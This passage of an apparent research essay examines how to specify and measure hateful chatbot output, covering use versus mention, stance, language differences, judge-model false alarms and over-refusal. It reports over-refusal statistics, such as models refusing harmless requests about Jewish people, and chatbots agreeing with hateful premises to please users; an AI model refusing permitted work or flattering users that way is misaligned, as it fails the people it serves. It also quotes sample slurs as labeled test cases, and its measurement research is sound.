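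The pattern requires the text to present the bias as fact, although one of its slot values is an inserted slur, which needn't state anything. It also doesn't cover hateful text that a user requests, so a requested leaflet against G would have to match one of the other six patterns. Those patterns can wrongly match ordinary chatbot replies. One covers predictions of harm as "inevitable or deserved", so it could match a reply that tells a worried member of G that more attacks are inevitable during an election campaign, even if the reply also explains how to stay safe.

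The disguised-hate pattern covers four kinds of deniability: claiming to be joking, quoting without condemning, posing a hypothetical and claiming academic neutrality. The opening of the neighborhood post, "I have nothing against group G", fits none of these. Quoting without condemning is also a poor sign of disguise in chatbot text, because a chatbot may reproduce an old poster at a teacher's request. The template requires the text to insult or threaten the group, but an annotator would have to decide whether a quoted insult counts.

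The manual spec adapts little for AI beyond its opening words, "System produces language that intends to". It otherwise keeps the Gab manual's tests, which depend on a human speaker's intentions and a particular audience. Corvi and colleagues, by contrast, define demeaning text by what it does to a group and don't mention intent.

The test of recoverability didn't use model output either, since all 2,000 posts came from people on Gab. GPT-5.4 couldn't properly apply the pattern for unsolicited bias because it had no request to compare the posts with. For digital empathy, the researchers instead used 764 samples from conversations with AI assistants and labeled each final reply in light of the earlier messages. They could have tested the hate specifications similarly, but they would have needed enough conversations with hateful replies.

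Results for human posts may not carry over to model-written text. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate speech detectors on text from language models and found that the detectors had trouble with hateful text from newer models. Even for the same target group, a detector could perform differently on model-written and human-written text. This evidence is only indirect, because those detectors are not judge models following a long specification, but it is a good reason to repeat the recoverability test on chatbot replies.

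It also remains untested whether any of the specs would improve the labels. Many researchers who use language models to label text barely define the concept they want labeled. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed a set of papers and found 29 labeling tasks, in 13 papers, where the concept was named in a word or short phrase with no attempt to define it. Only four tasks, in three papers, used detailed definitions with criteria for what to include and exclude. But the review cites a 2025 study by Halterman and Keith in which detailed definitions sometimes made a model's labels less accurate. A long spec with conflicting lists might well have the same effect, so it would be worth comparing each spec with a one-sentence definition before using it to evaluate a chatbot.

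## What a specification for model-generated text must contain

A chatbot's reply differs from a social media post in ways that affect how to label it. It answers a request, so the user may have requested or supplied the hateful words. Many requests are for translation, summary or fiction, where the model conveys someone else's words or invents a speaker. And because one model writes a huge number of replies in many languages, some patterns may be obvious only when many replies are examined together. The Gab manual does not cover most of this, and the specifications that o3 drafted cover only part of it.

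Agarwal and colleagues concede that their format may not suit concepts that depend jointly on what a user does and what a system does. Hate in a conversation seems to be such a concept. A simple remedy is to keep their patterns, which describe what a text does to a group, and add fields for the surrounding conversation:

| Field | What it records | Paired example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | How much text gets one label: a sentence, a reply, a conversation, or a rate over many replies | One crime story with a thief from G; 100 crime stories in which 70 of the thieves come from G |
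| Relation to the request | Whether the model added the content unprompted, wrote it on request, wrote it for an assigned persona, or agreed with a user's premise | An insult to G in a recipe; the same insult in a leaflet that the user ordered |
| Function | Whether the reply asserts, quotes, translates, summarizes, tells a story, labels data or answers hate | "Group G are vermin."; "The poster calls group G vermin." |
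| Stance | Whether the reply endorses, rejects or stays neutral on words that it quotes or gives to a character | "The poster was right about G."; "The poster lied about G." |
| Target | Which group the text attacks, and whether it attacks the members or only an institution | "People from G are thieves."; "G's government stole the money." |
| Act and severity | What the text does to the target, from negative generalization up to incitement | "Group G are bad neighbors."; "Burn G out of their homes tonight." |
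| Language and region | The language of the reply and the country whose usage applies | A word for G where it is neutral; the same word where it is a slur |
| Exclusions | Any rule that takes a matching text out of the count | A new leaflet against G; a translation of a leaflet that the user received |
| Borderline rule | What to do when the other fields don't settle the verdict | A villain's speech within a long story; a "story" that consists only of the speech |
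| Sources and version | The documents behind each rule, and the dated text of the specification | An insult about caste under version 1, which omits caste; the same insult under version 2, which lists it |

### The unit and the request

The best default unit is probably one reply with the request it answers. A single sentence is easier to label, but an annotator who sees only the sentence can't fill in the next three fields. A whole conversation is a better unit when a model's replies change over several turns, for example when it rejects a claim about G twice and accepts it the third time.

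Some patterns are visible only as a rate across many outputs. For *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (2026), Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues held workshops on erasure, one of the harms defined by Corvi and colleagues. In one scenario, a chatbot kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples. A participant thought a single story wasn't erasure, but the same assumption after 100 prompts would be. The crime stories in the table are similar, since no single story attacks G. It seems better to report the pattern separately, and compare its rate with the rate for other groups, than to call any of the stories hateful.

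The request matters because unprompted hate and requested hate have different causes. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful model output, reports that even well-aligned models can produce toxic or biased text in response to harmless prompts. Some of its examples are much milder than hate, such as letters of recommendation that favor male-coded language.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. One model reproduced a stock antisemitic figure of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral opening for a news item, wrote a harmless birth notice. The researchers left the prejudice in because historians need an accurate record, but they advise against a public chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation. Unlike a historian who requests such a passage, someone who asked about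 taverns might not recognize it as a period stereotype.

Tests that consist of hostile requests can't measure unprompted hate. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for negative, neutral and positive text about 34 groups. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced nothing hateful, while Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. But 4,320 of the 5,054 hateful texts came from prompts designed to bypass the models' safeguards. A score of zero on this test is therefore good evidence that a model refuses such requests, but much weaker evidence that it won't add hateful content when asked for something ordinary, such as a recipe.

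Agreement with a premise is the hardest relation to label. Suppose a user writes, "Group G are taking over the schools here, so where should I move?" A reply that begins "You're right to worry about them" endorses the claim, but annotators could reasonably disagree about whether recommending a town without addressing the claim is also agreement. I would count as agreement only replies that affirm the premise and record those that don't address it separately, because a user asking where to live may not want an argument.

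### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Group G are vermin" uses the words to attack G, while "The poster calls group G vermin" mentions them to report what someone said. The function field records this difference, which matters especially for counterspeech because people often have to repeat a claim to answer it.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on hateful statements paired with experts' answers. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the answers. Asked directly whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.89% of the answers.

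They then defined the distinction in the prompt, gave examples, and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. False alarms fell to 1.55%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. This is the best evidence that a function field would improve labels. GPT-4 is an old model, but quoted hate still misled one of the recent models Wang and Song tested.

Quotation marks are a poor substitute for the field. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the answers that contained them and 7% of those that didn't, though few answers had any, so the gap could be due to chance. People also leave the marks out in casual writing. A model can turn mention into use by dropping a few words. "The author argues that group G are parasites" summarizes a leaflet, but a summary that begins "Group G are parasites, so residents should act" asserts the leaflet's view instead of attributing it.

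A specification needs a separate field for stance because a writer can attack a group entirely through quotation. "Many people call group G vermin, and who can blame them?" attributes the insult to others and then endorses it. Gligorić and colleagues warn that a rule protecting counterspeech could let through hateful text that merely takes the form of counterspeech. A neutral stance suits a translation, where commentary would get in the way, but it may be inadequate when a user asks whether the quoted claim is true.

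### Target, act and severity

The wording of a text does not reliably show whether it attacks a group. *HateBench* tested eight detectors, including Google's Perspective, on 7,838 model-written texts about 34 groups. Perspective had an F1 score of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Much of the drop came from non-hateful texts, of which Perspective classified 82% correctly for GPT-3.5 and only 46% for GPT-4. About 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and some used it to praise a group.

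The researchers take this as a sign that detectors get worse as models improve. That may be partly right, but Becker and colleagues found that prompts designed to bypass safeguards make models swear even when the text isn't hateful. Some of GPT-4's swearing probably came from the prompts, so detectors might make fewer mistakes on ordinary conversations.

The name of a group can also cause a detector to flag harmless text. In the replication, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. Detectors flagged one text in which the speaker said gay people are awesome and was glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when the researchers went back to the original study's results, so they blamed the cutoff scores they had chosen for the detectors. An annotator who records target and act separately would enter "gay people" as the target of the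 speaker's text and no hostile act.

There is little reason to use a different severity scale for model-written text. Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen* describes a 2022 study in which most annotators took 90.5% of the machine-written examples for human writing and judged human and machine text about equally harmful, though the study used isolated statements. Some participants in workshops held by Nguyen and colleagues thought a company's AI should meet a higher standard than a friend, because people treat its answers as the company's own. That is a good reason to publish results for each product, but not to change the scale, because the act is the same whoever the speaker is.

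### Language and region

A model can answer the same question differently in two languages. During the Iran war in March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, put eight prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. Its *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that, across 800 replies, those in Persian often hedged or partly validated antisemitic premises that the English replies rejected.

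The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports an English and a Persian reply to researchers who asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism. The English reply said that the government does so systematically through policy, media and education. The Persian reply said only that, according to many observers, the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes in Iranian media is sometimes blurred.

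The Persian reply is evasive, but it doesn't attack Jews. An annotator using the fields above would record no hostile act, so the study is better evidence of unequal accuracy and an unequal tendency to challenge a premise than of unequal hate. A specification could cover that failure but should count it separately from hate. Otherwise, a model that gives vague answers in Persian could get the same score as one that insults people in Persian.

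Another prompt shows why annotators need to know the language. The question was whether American conduct had been "Jewish" in the sense of a derogatory Persian word from everyday speech. Several models answered it as an ordinary question about international relations. An annotator working from an English translation might make the same mistake, because the translated word can look like a strange but neutral adjective.

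Even within one language, a word for a minority may be its members' own name for themselves in one country and an insult in another. If a conversation doesn't reveal where the user lives, the annotator should record the region as unknown instead of assuming it is the same as their own.

### Exclusions and borderline cases

Annotators should keep excluded texts in the data, label the act and name the exclusion, but leave these texts out of the main total. If they discard every translation, nobody can later find out how often a model's translations were more hateful than the originals. The exemptions that companies publish, such as OpenAI's for text that a user supplies, are a reasonable starting list of exclusions.

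Some texts will remain doubtful under any rules. Microsoft reports that its model often wrote examples that the researchers had trouble labeling. For measurement, adding a "borderline" label is usually better than forcing annotators to choose between hateful and not hateful. If they find 30 hateful replies and 12 borderline ones among 10,000, the developer can report a range from 0.30% to 0.42%. Annotators should also note which field caused the doubt, because unclear fiction needs a different fix than unfamiliar slang. A filter has to block a text or let it through, so its operator also needs a default for borderline cases.

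### One sentence in five conversations

The sentence "Group G are parasites" appears in all of these replies:

- **Apartment:** A user asks whether a block is a good place to live. The reply praises the bus service and then adds the sentence.
- **Complaint:** A user says that group G have ruined the town and asks whether the chatbot agrees. The reply is "Yes. Group G are parasites."
- **Note:** A user finds a note in French on her door and asks what it says. The reply translates it.
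- **Speech:** A user asks for a story that consists only of a mayor's speech against group G. The reply has no plot and no other characters.
- **Answer:** A user wants to respond to a neighbor's post. The reply drafts, "You wrote, 'Group G are parasites.' That's a cruel thing to say about the families on our street."

| Field | Apartment | Complaint | Note | Speech | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
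| Unit judged | Reply with request | Reply with request | Reply with request | Reply with request | Reply with request |
| Relation to the request | Unprompted | Agrees with premise | Requested | Requested | Requested |
| Function | Assertion | Assertion | Translation | Fiction | Counterspeech |
| Stance | Nothing quoted | Endorses user's claim | Neutral | Unclear | Rejects |
| Target | All of G | All of G | All of G | All of G | All of G |
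| Act and severity | Dehumanization, third of six levels | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Language and region | English, Canada | English, Canada | French to English, Canada | English, Canada | English, Canada |
| Exclusion | None | None | Translation of user's text | Fiction, in doubt | Counterspeech |
| Borderline rule | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Applies | Not needed |
| Sources and version | Gab manual, version 1 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
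| Verdict | Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | Borderline | Not hateful |

The apartment and complaint replies are hateful because the model states the sentence in its own voice and no exclusion applies. The user who complained invited agreement, but the model didn't have to agree. The two replies need different fixes because one model brings up G for no reason and the other agrees with users to please them.

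The note is hateful, and whoever left it on the door may have committed a crime, but the translation isn't hateful, because the user needs to know what the note says. In the drafted answer, the quotation identifies the claim the user is rejecting.

The speech is borderline because, without the word "story" in the request, the reply would be a speech that anyone could deliver at a rally. A novelist might still ask for exactly this and write the rest of the chapter herself. The fiction exclusion would clearly apply if the user had also requested the crowd's reactions or a rival who answers the mayor.

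A classifier that reads only the sentence has to label all five replies alike, so it gets at least two of them wrong.

### Refusals

A chatbot could avoid every hateful verdict by refusing to discuss group G at all. It would then be useless to the woman with the note, so a measure of hateful output needs a measure of unnecessary refusals beside it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both for 21 open-weight models. These results cover many kinds of harm besides hate:

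| Model | Gave unsafe replies to toxic requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe replies (r = −0.03). Airavata refused far more harmless requests than Llama and also gave many more unsafe replies. The figures for unsafe replies are less certain than those for refusals, because the two judge models' ratings differed much more on harm than on refusal.

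Models also refuse more often for some target groups than for others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) used 800 hostile requests with a blank for the target, which was filled in with 41 groups. Among religious groups, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Most models also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, but GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

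A model that refuses to write plainly hateful text about Jews should also refuse to write the same text about Taoists, even if propaganda against Jews is more dangerous. The difference in danger may justify extra care in doubtful cases. A developer who reports only an average refusal rate won't notice that a model refuses these requests for one group and complies for the other.

Stronger protection can also burden the people it is meant to help. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, according to Al Hasan and Biswas. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. By contrast, Airavata gave unsafe replies to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any combination of group and model in the study.

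These models are old or small, and the problem has eased. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic tests of over-refusal close to saturated for six recent models, so they barely distinguish the models. But those tests may miss particular functions. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text to remove the hate, a harmless task. They refused 2.7% to 32.5% of requests, depending on the model and dataset. Developers should therefore test harmless requests for each function as well as for each group.

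A specification also needs a rule for partial refusals. One model that Khorramrouz and Levy tested gave a disclaimer about stereotypes, then wrote an essay arguing that Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs at technology firms. The annotator should label the essay by its content, since the user can delete the disclaimer.

### False alarms at low rates

Hateful replies from a good chatbot are rare, and a judge model that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 0.1% of replies are hateful. The judge catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). For 100,000 replies, the expected result is:

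| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of replies, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. Changes in the true rate are also hard to detect. If the developer had halved it from 0.2% to 0.1%, the share of flagged replies would have fallen only from 1.18% to 1.09%.

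*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity on texts that people have also labeled, and reporting the uncertainty. If $f$ is the share of replies flagged, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the true rate $\pi$ satisfies

$$f = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With the numbers above, this gives the right answer of 0.1%, but it is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity, $c$. If the developer believes the specificity is 99.1%, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.21%, and if they believe it is 98.9%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. A test on 1,000 harmless replies would typically miss the true specificity by about 0.3 percentage points, so it can't distinguish these cases.

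It is usually less work for people to read everything the judge flags. Here they would read 1,089 replies and find about 90 hateful ones, but they would still need to estimate how many the judge missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would probably contain no hateful ones, so a separate set of known hateful replies is a better test of the judge's sensitivity, if it resembles what the chatbot writes.

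Judge models can look much better in published results than they would in use. GPT-5-mini, the judge that Becker and colleagues used, caught 91.8% of the hateful texts in the original HateBench data, and 81.7% of its flags were correct. But 46% of the texts in that dataset were hateful, and the judge also flagged 748 of the 4,197 harmless ones, or about 18%. If only 0.1% of replies were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 18% of all replies, and roughly one flag in 200 would be correct.

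That calculation is probably too pessimistic for a modern chatbot, because many of the texts were profane or incoherent. The judge made no mistakes on 200 samples from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, but most of those were probably refusals, which are easy to label. Even if all 200 had been ordinary replies, a judge with a false alarm rate of around 1% could have labeled them all correctly. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases if the true rate were 0.1%.

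### Testing a draft

The usual test of a specification is whether annotators who work separately agree. They should compare their answers field by field, because low agreement on the verdict doesn't show what to fix. If they agree on the target and act but not on the stance, the specification's writers know to revise the definition of stance.

High agreement can also mean that the test was easy. The annotators for *HateBench* reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846, far above the 0.25 for the hate label in the Gab corpus, but many of the texts came from prompts that asked for something plainly negative or positive about a group. Agreement was 0.961 on text from GPT-4 but only 0.610 on text from OPT, an older model with less coherent output. A sample for testing a draft should therefore include plenty of polite hostility, fiction and partial agreement, even if these are rare in real use.

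Paired cases test whether annotators respond to the right feature. The writers take a reply and change only one field, for instance by turning "The leaflet claims that" into "It's true that". Annotators get credit only if they label both versions correctly. Someone who flags every text would label half the texts correctly but would get no pairs right. The writers can also change the target. If replacing group G with another protected group changes the verdict, either the specification justifies the difference or the annotator has made a mistake.

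The writers should also apply a rival specification to the same conversations. The recoverability score that Agarwal and colleagues developed would measure how far the two specifications make the same distinctions, but the replies they classify differently are often more informative. If 50 replies count under the rival but not under the draft, and 40 of them propose laws against G, the two teams can argue about whether to include policy proposals instead of about the meaning of "hate".

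People in the targeted groups may notice problems that none of these tests reveal. Nguyen and colleagues held six two-hour workshops with 23 people to review Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure. Participants described their experiences, proposed definitions and examples, labeled test sentences, and then read and criticized the definition. They mostly agreed with it, but said it left out failures to credit a minority's cultural contributions.

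They also disputed the boundaries of erasure. Many labeled "No straight people are allowed here" harmful but not erasure, because they thought erasure depended on a group's position in society. They accepted a women-only event, but objected when the announcement told trans women to stop invading women's spaces. Someone writing a rule about exclusion would learn more from these two announcements than from general approval of the draft.

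For other concepts, the researchers recommend at least collecting experiences, labeling examples and reviewing the written definition. The order matters because people who see a finished definition tend to say it looks reasonable. Organizers should therefore ask directly what is missing. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) goes further by having community members help develop the definition, which gives them more influence but takes more of their time.

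Reviewers can't represent everyone a specification affects. All the workshops took place in New York, 17 of the 23 participants were between 25 and 34, and the group leaned liberal. The researchers also did not test whether the participants' suggestions led to better labels. A specification for Persian replies about Jews would need reviewers who know how Persian speakers talk about Jews, and some of them should be Jewish. The reviewers will probably disagree, and the writers should publish each disagreement with the version of the specification it affected.
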